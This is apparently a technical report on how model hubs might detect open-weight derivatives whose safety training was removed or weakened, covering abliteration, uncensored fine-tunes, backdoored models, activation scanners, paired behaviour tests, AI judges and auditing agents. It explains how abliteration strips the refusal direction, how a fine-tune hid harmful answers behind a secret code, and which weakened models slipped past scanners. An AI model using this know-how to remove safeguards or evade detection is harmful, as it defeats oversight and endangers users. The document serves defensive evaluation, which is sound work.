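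Standard abliteration should leave a more recognisable trace. The maker finds the direction r in the activations that is associated with refusing, scaled to length 1, and removes it from the output of each edited matrix by replacing W with W − r(rᵀW), where rᵀ is r written as a row. The difference, ΔW = −r(rᵀW), has one nonzero singular value, and its output direction is r, up to a change of sign, in every edited matrix. A hub that had already found r in the base model could look for this pattern in a new upload. Finding it would be strong evidence of abliteration, but its absence would not show that the model's refusals are intact, because makers can remove them in other ways.

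### Watching the changed directions in use

A tester can learn what a change to the weights does by observing when the model uses it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) developed a way to do this without the fine-tuning data. They wanted to catch backdoors, hidden rules that make a model behave differently when a secret phrase appears. A backdoored model might refuse a request for malware unless the request includes the phrase.

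They compute ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write most directly to the model's activations, and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each, for a total of 40 per layer. As the model processes text, they measure the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

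The normal range for each direction runs from the lowest to the highest similarity seen in ordinary conversations. The method flags a new input if any of its tokens falls outside any of the ranges, then widens those ranges to include it. If the first n − 1 conversations set the range, the next one has at most a 1/n chance of setting a new high and at most a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, that limit is 4%. In the backdoor experiments, the actual rate was below 1%.

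Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. Their summary gives a detection rate of 93–100%, but that range fits only eight of them. In the ninth, an adapter with several triggers, the method flagged 66.7% of the triggered cases by the time the model had finished answering, and 27.3% before it began. They suspected that the triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations. When they repeated the experiment with rarer trigger words, detection after the full answer rose only to 69.7%, so this probably explains only part of the problem.

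The method also detected broader changes less consistently. In three models that other teams had trained to forget a subject or to stop producing harmful content, it flagged between 36.2% and 95.4% of the requests on those subjects. A safety regression is more like these changes than like a backdoor, since it can affect many kinds of request and needs no special phrase.

The method checks individual inputs, so it suits an inference host better than a hub. A hub would have to supply its own inputs and would miss a backdoor if none of them contained the trigger.

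Zhong and Raghunathan tried a version that a hub could use before release. They ran a million conversations through the official instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. For each direction, they collected the conversations most and least similar to it and asked GPT-5.1 to describe what they had in common. The descriptions mentioned refusals for 5.5% of Llama's directions, 5.4% of Qwen's and 1.6% of OLMo's.

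If a similar analysis of a hobbyist's fine-tune found many directions connected with refusals, a hub would have good reason to test the fine-tune further, but it would not know whether the refusals had been strengthened or weakened. The analysis can also miss things. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the OLMo training data that the researchers sampled, but none of the descriptions for OLMo mentioned politics. The researchers reasonably conclude that data can be present in training without changing behaviour much, and they recommend checking any finding against the model's behaviour.

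All of this requires the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to the fine-tuned weights alone, it worked perfectly for some models and little better than chance for others.

### Scanning for the structure of safety training

A more direct approach is to check whether the model internally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes Google Cloud's Activation-based Model Scanner. The tool relies on the observation that safety training tends to separate a model's activations for the two kinds of request.

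The scanner starts with 16 pairs of prompts that have similar wording but different intent. For example, one prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home, and its partner asks how to build a birdhouse. A second set of 16 pairs contrasts attempts to override the model's instructions with ordinary instructions, and a third set of 16 contrasts requests that a model should refuse with acceptable ones.

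The scanner runs each prompt through the model and records the activations at the last token. It averages them separately for the harmful and harmless prompts, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction. It then measures how far each prompt lies along that direction and calculates a separation score:

separation = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ typical spread within each group.

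If the harmful prompts average 9, the harmless ones average 1 and the spread in each group is 2, the separation is 4. The scanner repeats this at several of the model's middle layers and keeps the highest separation as the score for that set of prompts. The lowest of the three sets' scores decides the result. The model passes if that score is above 3.5, receives a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical if it is below 2.

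A second check compares the model with a clean copy of the model it is supposed to be. The model fails if the cosine similarity between their directions is 0.8 or less, or if the separation has changed by 20% or more. This check is closer than the first to a test for safety regressions because it measures what has changed. The hub has to know the base model to use it, but it can store the base's directions in about 50 kilobytes and does not need to rerun the base each time.

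The whole scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. It is fast partly because the model only reads the prompts and does not write answers. Because the scan produces no new text or images, it might also help with the legal problem of testing for child sexual abuse material, though Messenger did not include that subject.

### How well the scanner works

Messenger tested 14 models: seven standard instruction-tuned releases, two pretrained-only models, two abliterated models and three uncensored fine-tunes. He gave each model 20 harmful prompts and measured its compliance rate. Models with higher separation tended to comply less, with a correlation of −0.546 (−1 would be a perfect downward line). Squaring that figure suggests separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. When Messenger compared only the models' rankings, the relationship was weaker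 and no longer statistically significant.

He chose the thresholds using the same 14 models, which would inflate any accuracy figure for them. To reduce this problem, he recalculated the thresholds 14 times, each time leaving out one model and then classifying it. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71%.

Two of the four errors were arguably problems with the labels. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 is a standard release, so Messenger expected it to pass, but its separation was only 1.39 and it complied with 95% of the harmful prompts. The scanner rated an abliterated Llama critical instead of the expected warning, and that model complied with 93%. The other two errors were more serious, because the scanner passed models that complied with nearly every harmful prompt.

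The Mistral result also shows why a hub looking for regressions should not rely on the thresholds alone. Any faithful derivative of that model would probably count as critical too, even if its maker had not weakened it.

The scores are imprecise. Messenger estimated how much they would vary with a different selection of prompts, and the median 95% confidence interval was 3.36 points wide, more than twice the distance between the warning and pass thresholds. For 26 of the 42 scores (three for each model), the interval included the pass threshold, so a slightly different set of prompts could have changed the result. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval instead of the score. By that standard, four of the seven standard releases would fall below the pass threshold on harmful content.

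### Four kinds of modification

Messenger explains the hits and misses by sorting modifications into four classes. The table gives one example of each, with its separation on harmful content and its compliance rate.

| Modification | Example | Separation | Compliance | Threshold check | Comparison with clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed or never added | Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | 1.32 | 95% | Critical | Fails |
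| Standard abliteration | Abliterated Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33 | 93% | Warning | Fails |
| Abliteration that only rotates the direction | Abliterated Gemma-2-9B | 4.54 | 100% | Passes | Fails at some layers |
| Fine-tuning that changes only behaviour | DarkIdol 1.2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.45 | 97% | Passes | Passes |

Dolphin is the easiest case. Its makers trained it on data without refusals, and its activations barely differ between harmful and harmless requests. The pretrained-only Llama models are similar, with separations below 0.7.

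The two abliterated models were made with different methods. The maker of the Llama version used the standard edit, which reduced the separation from 5.67 to 3.33 and turned the refusal direction sharply away from the original, with a cosine similarity of only 0.30 at one layer. The maker of the Gemma version found that the standard edit did not work properly on Gemma's architecture and used another method. That method reduced the separation only from 4.66 to 4.54, but compliance rose from 5% to 100%. The scanner's thresholds therefore missed this 95-percentage-point safety regression, the largest among the modified models that Messenger tested alongside their originals.

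Messenger counts the Gemma model as caught by the comparison with its clean original, but that result depends on which layer the hub checks. At the layer where the original's separation is highest, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the scanner's limits. At other layers, the similarity fell as low as 0.70. A hub would have to check many layers to catch this model, and each additional check adds a chance of wrongly flagging a sound model.

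It is hard to say how often that would happen, because the 14 models include no ordinary third-party fine-tune, such as one trained on legal documents or medical questions. Such training could also shift the directions somewhat, and a hub would receive far more of these models than abliterated ones. Someone needs to test the scanner on many harmless derivatives to judge whether 0.8 is a sensible limit.

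DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, presents a deeper problem because its activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as the original's, and in nearly the same direction. Messenger checked layers from 20% to 90% of the way through the model, and the separation never fell below 4. The model seems to retain the distinction but no longer act on it. Messenger suggests that the training may have mainly changed the last layers, which determine the output words, but he did not confirm this.

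Subtracting the weights would show where DarkIdol differs from Llama, but a harmless fine-tune would also differ. Neither the size of the change nor the scanner's result would show that compliance had risen from 57% to 97%. Quantisation seems to be less of an obstacle. In an earlier trial, compressing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits reduced its separation only from 5.67 to 5.42, and a compressed Dolphin model still counted as critical.

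Messenger advises against using the scanner as the only safety check. He recommends using it to quickly find models that need attention, then testing the actual answers of every model that passes.

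## Testing a derivative's behaviour against its base

To catch a model like DarkIdol, which passes the Activation-based Model Scanner, a hub has to send it harmful requests and compare its answers with those of the base model.

### Running the comparison

The tester chooses a set of harmful requests, then runs the base and the derivative on all of them under the same settings. A person or another AI model judges whether each answer complies or refuses. The safety regression is the derivative's compliance rate minus the base's.

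Test settings include the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a word other than the most probable one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable word. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuned Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while fine-tuned Mistral models showed no clear difference. A hub that tested a Llama base at zero and its derivative at 0.7 could mistake the effect of temperature for lost safety training. Both models also need to be tested with the same system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation.

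Some requests are much better than others for comparing a derivative with its base, because models answer them more consistently. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four unmodified models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, with varying temperatures and random seeds (the numbers that fix a model's random choices). Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent answers to 89% of the requests for copyrighted text and to none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A test with many copyright requests would therefore produce very noisy results about a fairly minor harm.

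### Counting lost and gained refusals

Suppose a hub sends 100 harmful requests to a base model and its derivative, with these results:

| | Derivative refuses | Derivative complies |
|---|---|---|
| Base refuses | 83 | 12 |
| Base complies | 2 | 3 |

The base refuses 95 of 100 requests. The derivative complies with 12 of those 95 but refuses 2 that the base complied with, so it refuses 85 in total. The compliance rate has risen from 5% to 15%, a regression of 10 percentage points.

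An exact McNemar test shows whether chance could easily explain this result. It uses only the 14 requests on which the models differ, not the 86 on which they agree. If fine-tuning had not changed the overall refusal rate, each of the 14 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The probability of 12 or more heads in 14 tosses is (91 + 14 + 1) ÷ 16,384, or about 0.0065. Doubling it to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.013.

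Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon recommend the one-sided version in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), because they only want to know whether a model has deteriorated. Here it gives a p-value of about 0.006. Either version is reasonable, as long as the hub chooses before seeing the results.

With only 20 requests, a derivative that lost two refusals and gained none would also have a regression of 10 points. But two fair coin tosses land the same way half the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.5, and the hub would have almost no evidence that anything had changed. The hub would need at least six losses and no gains, a regression of 30 points, to get a p-value below 0.05.

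Comparing the models request by request is more precise than comparing their overall rates as if they came from separate tests. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring this pairing would typically overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 on the accuracy tests they studied. Pairing helps less in the refusal example, reducing the standard error from about 4.2 points to 3.7, because both models refuse most requests.

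A hub needs a minimum size for regressions as well as a threshold for p, because a small p-value does not mean that the regression is large. In the first example, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 17 points. If the hub had used 2,000 requests and again found 12 losses and 2 gains, the p-value would be the same but the regression would be only half a point. The threshold for p also has to allow for false alarms from testing many uploads.

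A derivative may lose its refusals on only one subject. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine results from several tests. Pooling all the answers works best when a model has deteriorated everywhere, and using the largest drop works best when the damage is confined to one test. Fisher's method, which combines the tests' p-values, is a compromise between the two. A hub that pooled all the answers could miss a model that had lost only its refusals on cyberattacks, especially if cyberattacks were a small part of the test.

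Hubs should not copy the method that the same paper suggests for saving computation. The team ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which its score never changed. Dropping these nearly halved the test, and the remaining questions still showed most of the changes caused by compression. In a safety test, the same method would drop the requests that the base model refuses every time. These include the most clearly dangerous requests, and abliteration can reverse those refusals.

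### Random variation

A model's answer can change even when its weights haven't. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B on accuracy tests at temperature zero, sometimes with different software or hardware, and 1.3% to 2.8% of its scores changed. Tiny rounding errors can add up and alter a word, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Refusals seem to vary more. Larsen sorted answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and found that between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, got more than one label across the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did. Some of this variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave identical answers different labels.

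The McNemar test allows for this noise, since an unchanged model should gain about as many refusals as it loses, but the noise still makes small regressions harder to detect. Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. The extra answers do not count as extra requests, because answers to the same request tend to be alike. A hub could average the answers to each request into a compliance score and use a version of the test that Kübler and colleagues developed for scores other than zero and one.

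Training also introduces randomness. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, one version complied with 73% of 440 unsafe requests and another with 82%. Some of that gap came from randomness in the answers, but a hub can't test one model and assume that another trained the same way will behave identically.

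### Judging the answers

A hub would need an AI judge to label thousands of answers, and the judge's mistakes can create a regression or hide one. Suppose it recognises 90% of compliant answers and mistakes 5% of refusals for compliance. If these error rates are the same for both models, a true regression of 10 points will appear as 8.5 points:

measured regression = (0.90 − 0.05) × true regression.

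The bigger danger is that the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose both models comply with 5% of requests, but fine-tuning has changed the derivative's style so that the judge mistakes 15% of its refusals for compliance. The base's measured compliance rate will be about 9% and the derivative's about 19%. The hub would find a regression of 9.5 points in a model that complies no more often than its base, and testing more requests would only make the false result look more certain.

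AI judges can perform very badly on difficult answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) assembled 6,642 answers from four models, mostly to requests altered to get past refusals. One AI judge had marked every answer as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other AI judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their accuracy varied with the model, the style of attack and the subject.

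That is much harder than judging answers to plain requests, because the researchers left out all the answers the first judge rated safe, including most of the obvious refusals. But GPT-5 agreed almost perfectly with Sokhansanj in his tests of uncensored models. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports a level of agreement between these two. Two people labelled 240 answers, deliberately including many on which automatic judges had disagreed, and found 132 clear enough to call either safe or harmful. GPT-4o matched them on 103 of those, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on 102.

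*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising explicit harms such as violence.

The hub also has to decide whether partial answers count as compliance. In Larsen's tests, Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of requests and partly complied with 14.4%. Its compliance rate was therefore about 7% without the partial answers and 21.5% with them.

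Pairing greatly reduces the amount of human checking needed. In the example of 100 requests, a person would need to read only the 14 pairs of answers that differ, not all 200 answers. This would expose most false alarms, but not a lost refusal that the judge had missed.

### Fine-tuning under controlled conditions

A study by the National Research Council of Canada from June 2026 shows how much the choice of test matters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions from four sources. Four of the datasets had answers that the researchers could check, so for each model and dataset they picked the version that had learned its task best, as a developer probably would. This is the share of those versions' answers that Llama Guard judged harmful:

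| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School maths problems | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes/no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Five of the 16 fine-tuned models scored better than their bases, and several others barely changed. The rise for Qwen 8B after training on maths was about four answers out of 1,840. Safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes through the training data and then recovered, and the researchers do not know why.

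The two highest figures are misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often responded to unsafe questions with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The figures therefore count a decline in the models' ability to answer questions as a loss of safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of a derivative's answers, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model. A hub could treat high perplexity as a sign that the answers may be nonsense. They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format that the derivative was trained to handle. This could also reveal real problems, since other researchers have found that models sometimes answer harmful questions in multiple-choice form when they would otherwise refuse them.

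The choice of questions could reverse the conclusion even when the answers made sense. After its maths training, Llama 8B had a much lower harmfulness rate than its base on one set of questions and a higher rate on another. The result also depended on the judge. For the models trained on Alpaca's general instructions, the researchers added a judge that only decides whether the model complied. As training continued, Llama 1B complied more by this judge's measure, while its answers became less harmful by Llama Guard's. Both results could be right, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with harmless general information.

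Hubs need to settle on the questions and the judge before testing any derivative, and to publish both, because a result such as "3 points worse than its base" means little without them.

### Measurements of public models

The Canadian team made its own derivatives, while Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested 14 models that anyone could download. The tests were part of their work on the *Safety Direction Adapter*, a repair for lost safety training. The researchers compared 12 of the models with the other two, the safety-trained releases Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They used 15 public test sets covering harmful requests, cyberattacks, harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and general ability. Three AI judges voted on each answer.

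The table gives the change from the base in percentage points for eight of the 12, with positive numbers meaning worse:

| Model | Base | Loss of safety | Increase in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| code-instruct | Llama | +3.1 | −12.6 |
| Abliterated | Llama | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | −6.2 | +0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | +13.5 | +9.0 |
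| hh_harmful | Qwen | +2.7 | +18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Qwen | −0.5 | +23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | −18.5 | +29.7 |

Safety scores fell by an average of 4.9 points across the eight models in the Llama group and rose by an average of 0.7 across the four Qwen derivatives. These averages do not estimate how often models on Hugging Face lose safety training, because the researchers favoured models with well-documented pages and deliberately included some unsafe ones.

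The Llama average probably also exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning. One of the eight models is the pretrained-only Llama-3.2-1B, which never had safety training and scored 17.5 points below the Instruct version. Two others, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, probably descend from it. When Han and Takahashi compared one weight matrix in each model with the Instruct version's, the difference was 18.3% for all three and at most 3.8% for the other five. Without the three, the average loss falls to 0.9 points. A hub that compared Aegis-SFT-DPO's safety score with the Instruct version's would wrongly accuse its maker, who had trained it on a content-safety dataset, of weakening safeguards that its base never had.

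The abliterated model's loss of 1.9 points is surprisingly small. Dombrowski and colleagues abliterated the same Llama model and saw its compliance on biology rise from 2% to 67%. Han and Takahashi gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which may have restored some of the lost refusals. Their base model also scored only 55.8 out of 100 on safety, so it had fewer refusals to lose. This maker's edit may also have worked poorly. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the system prompt, so a hub should test without one even if it also tests with one.

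The judges are another reason for caution. All three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers. When the researchers relied on a single judge, their repair sometimes appeared to worsen safety instead of improving it. Even the majority made obvious mistakes, counting an answer that began "I'm sorry but I cannot assist" as a successful attack and an answer about when Pikachu was introduced as a refusal. Han and Takahashi treat the percentages as rough indications.

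### Refusing too much

A lower compliance rate is not always an improvement, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score and be useless. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a derivative made for operating software tools, did 18.5 points better on safety than its base but also refused far more harmless requests.

A hub can guard against this by adding harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, one of the sources the Canadian team used, has 250 such requests, along with 200 unsafe ones. The McNemar test works the same way here, except that new refusals count against the derivative. These harmless requests would also help expose a broken model, because one that replies to everything with a single letter will fail them too.

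Testing harmless requests can also show that a developer has fixed a problem in the base model. Code-instruct's refusal rate on harmless requests was 12.6 points lower than the Llama release's, and it scored 3.1 points lower on safety. Many programmers would accept that trade, so a hub that published only the safety loss would describe the model poorly.

### Auditing agents

A fixed set of requests can miss a model that behaves badly only in special circumstances. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) instead had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate fine-tuned models as an agent, choosing its own tests and then giving each model a risk score from 0 to 10.

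The models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where customers upload training data and OpenAI trains the model on its own computers. The researchers prepared eight malicious models using attacks that OpenAI's checks had not stopped, and five harmless ones. In one attack, the training data taught the model a secret code. The model refused harmful requests in ordinary English but answered them in the code. The agent read three training examples, worked out the code, used it to ask how to make a bomb and got a harmful answer.

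Without the training data, the agent would have had little chance of guessing the code. The researchers ran 20 audits of each model with various combinations of evidence. They then set the risk threshold so that about 1% of the audits of harmless models gave a false alarm:

| Evidence available to the agent | Share of audits that detected the attack |
|---|---|
| Answers to its own questions | 1.4% |
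| Results on 330 standard harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, its own questions and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the training data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

A hub usually doesn't have a derivative's training data, so the first two rows are the best guide to what the same agent could do at a hub. Some uploaders link to their datasets, but a hub cannot easily confirm that they trained on them.

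Even the 56.2% figure is based on limited evidence. The false-alarm rate comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with all the tools fell to 6.2%. The agent often gave harmless models high scores, sometimes with good reason. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

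A hub's task could be easier for two reasons. First, a hub has the weights of both models, which the agent did not, so it could combine questioning with the weight and activation checks. Second, most people who post "uncensored" models want them to answer plain requests, because their users want that. A standard test should detect a much larger share of these models than the 19.4% it detected among attacks designed to escape notice. The test would still protect poorly against an uploader who hides harmful behaviour behind a code or a secret phrase.

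### Worse than its base or too compliant

Once a hub has reliable results, it needs a standard for judging them. A relative standard limits how much more a derivative may comply than its base. An absolute standard limits its compliance rate whatever the base does. Two of the Canadian team's models would get opposite results if the relative standard allowed no increase and the absolute standard allowed up to 10% harmful answers:

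| Model | Base | Derivative | Relative standard | Absolute standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, trained on science questions | 27.0% | 14.2% | Passes | Fails |
| Llama 8B, trained on maths problems | 5.1% | 6.9% | Fails | Passes |

The Qwen derivative gave twice as many harmful answers as the Llama derivative, but fewer than its own base model. The Llama derivative gave slightly more than its base.

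The relative standard is better for telling developers about damage they have caused, since it excludes faults inherited from the base model. It protects users much less when the base is permissive. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the official Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of a set of harmful requests, so somebody who wanted to post a model that complies with such requests could pass the relative test just by starting from that one.

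Small losses can also add up. If a hub let each model score up to 5 points below its immediate parent, five successive derivatives could each lose 4 points and pass, leaving the last one 20 points below the original. This is another reason to compare every derivative with the original safety-trained release.

An absolute limit would treat equally compliant models alike, but whether a model passed would depend heavily on the test. Messenger found that the same Mistral release complied with 95% of his 20 harmful prompts, compared with about 70% in *Refuse without Refusal*. A limit of 80% would have failed the model on Messenger's test and passed it on the other. A hub that flagged a hobbyist's derivative for complying with 70% of harmful requests would also have to flag Mistral's own release or explain why the company deserved an exemption.

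## Error rates, cost and evasion

A hub that has chosen a test and a limit must then apply them to tens of thousands of uploads a month. Very few of those uploads have had their safety training weakened on purpose, so even a fairly accurate check can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

### How many models arrive

Estimates of the upload rate on Hugging Face range from about 76,000 to 102,000 models a month. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer figures, gives 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later, a rise of about 76,000 a month. By about the end of October, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960, which suggests the pace had hardly changed. These are net increases, so they omit models that people uploaded and later deleted. Older estimates are higher. AI World's *Hugging Face's two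 million models and counting* (2025) found that the hub's second million took 335 days, or about 91,000 a month, and TechInsights (2025) put the rate at 140 an hour, or about 102,000 a month.

An assumption of 100,000 uploads a month is therefore reasonable, if slightly high. Automation could raise the number. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, counting datasets and demos as well as models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

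The number of weakened models is much less certain. Garcia and colleagues counted about 338 original weakened models per month after Heretic's release, with an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each, or about 1,150 models a month in total. A fair assumption is therefore 1,000 a month for models whose makers wanted fewer refusals. This figure leaves out nearly all models that lost their safety training by accident.

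### False alarms

Suppose a check catches 80% of weakened models and has a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 uploads, it correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 weakened models. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 sound ones, which is 4,950. Only 800 of the 5,750 flags are right, or 14%. In general:

share of flags that are right = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false alarms).

The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate and on how common weakened models are:

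| Weakened models per 100,000 uploads | False-positive rate | Weakened models flagged | Sound models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 800 | 495 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 4,000 | 475 | 89% |

Catching more of the weakened models only slightly raises the share of flags that are correct. If the first check in the table caught all 1,000 instead of 800, 17% of its flags would be correct. Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises that share far more and also saves staff time. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each flagged model, 5,750 flags take about 1,440 hours a month, enough work for nine full-time employees. With a tenth of the false alarms, two employees could do the work.

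Hubs already face this problem with malware. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compared malware scanners on a public collection of 252 benign and 84 malicious model files. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 79 of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 16 of the benign ones, a false-positive rate of 6.3%. On that collection 83% of its flags were correct, but a quarter of the files were malicious, a far higher share than on a real hub.

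Ali and Case then ran their own scanner on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face over six weeks in spring 2026. They found 41 malicious models, and PickleScan detected 23 (56%) of them. If PickleScan also wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless uploads, it would raise more than 6,600 false alarms, and about one flag in 290 would be correct. The real share of correct flags is probably higher, because many uploads use formats that cannot contain hostile code. Still, a scanner that performs well on a balanced test set can be nearly useless as the sole basis for removing files from a hub.

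The same comparison shows that a detector can fail on unfamiliar models. DynaHug, a scanner trained only on how text-generation models normally load, flagged every file in the collection, sound or malicious. A safety scanner with thresholds set on official releases could similarly misclassify the medical, legal and foreign-language fine-tunes common on hubs, none of which Messenger tested.

A hub would need a large trial to show that a check's false-alarm rate is low. If a check raises no false alarms on n sound models, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ali and Case's scanner raised none on 252, which is compatible with a rate of 1.2%, or about 1,200 false alarms per 100,000 sound uploads. To be confident that the rate is below 0.5%, a hub would have to run the check on about 600 sound models without a false alarm.

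The hub can reduce chance false alarms in the paired behaviour test by setting a stricter p-value threshold. A threshold of 0.05 wrongly flags at most about 5% of unchanged models, and one of 0.005 at most about 0.5%. The stricter threshold would miss the derivative that lost 12 refusals and gained two on 100 questions, since its one-sided p-value was about 0.0065. With 200 questions and the same proportions, 24 lost and four gained, the p-value drops to about 0.00009. Asking more questions therefore lets the hub reduce false alarms without missing more regressions. More questions will not help if the judge misreads one model's style or the hub has picked the wrong base.

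### Computing time

Messenger's activation scan took 10 to 40 seconds per model on one A100 graphics processor (GPU), and his behaviour test took another two to three minutes. At 25 seconds each, scanning 100,000 models a month would take about 694 GPU-hours, which one GPU running day and night could handle. Testing the behaviour of all of them at 150 seconds each would take about 4,167 GPU-hours, which would need six GPUs. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, the scans would cost about $2,100 a month and the tests about $12,500.

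Those figures are too low for a thorough test. Messenger asked each model only 20 questions and stopped every answer at 256 tokens. At the same speed, 500 questions would take 25 times as long, or about 104,000 GPU-hours a month. A GPU can answer many questions at once, so a well-organised system would need far fewer. The hub could also stop answers earlier, since refusals reliably appear near the beginning, and Messenger looked for them only in the first 250 characters. However, a judge that sees only the opening of an answer cannot tell whether the rest is harmful or nonsense. The hub could save some time by testing each base model once and keeping the answers.

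The timings also come from models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, but some of the most popular weakened models are far larger. Four of the 30 models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Two of those four were versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with about 750 billion parameters.

One of those two has 763 billion parameters at 8 bits each, so its weights take up about 763 gigabytes. Messenger's A100 had 40 gigabytes of memory, so the hub would need at least 20 of them just to load the model. If computing time grows in proportion to size, a test that takes 150 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about four GPU-hours on this one. If 1,000 of the month's uploads were that big, they would need about 4,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the other 99,000 combined. The largest open model that 华尔街见闻 mentions has 2.78 trillion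 parameters and would need more than 14 GPU-hours at the same rate.

This method overstates the computation needed for many very large models, which use only part of their weights for each token, but they still need enough memory to hold all of them. Small models lower the total cost. Models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads of models whose size is known, according to 华尔街见闻, and many uploads are probably quicker to test than Messenger's. A hub also has no reason to run a refusal test on a speech recogniser or a weather model.

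Hugging Face can thus afford the computing, though a small volunteer-run hub might struggle to pay for screening the largest models. Skipping those models to save money would make little sense, because bad actors gain more from removing the safety training of larger models.

### Screening in stages

A hub can avoid most of the cost by starting with the information it already has. Many makers of weakened models put "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic" in the name so people can find them, which means the hub can find them without a detector. Besides the two DeepSeek versions, the trending list included an uncensored Qwen image generator with 2.18 million downloads and an uncensored 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1.73 million. Compressed copies often keep the original's name, and when they don't, the hub may be able to trace them by their weights.

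Some models have lost safety training without a name or description that shows it. These include most accidental losses, copies with blank model cards, and uploads whose makers expect trouble. A name can also overstate the loss, since an "abliterated" model may have kept most of its refusals. The hub should therefore use names to decide which models to test first, and then measure how much each has changed by testing it.

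After reading the names, tags and cards, the hub could scan the remaining uploads cheaply and save the behaviour test for four groups:

- models that describe themselves as weakened
- models that the scan flags
- models that many people download
- a random sample of everything else

Download counts are a useful trigger for testing because a small share of models gets most of the downloads. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. The hub could cover nearly all downloads by testing about 1,500 of each month's 100,000 uploads as they became popular, using about 63 GPU-hours a month.

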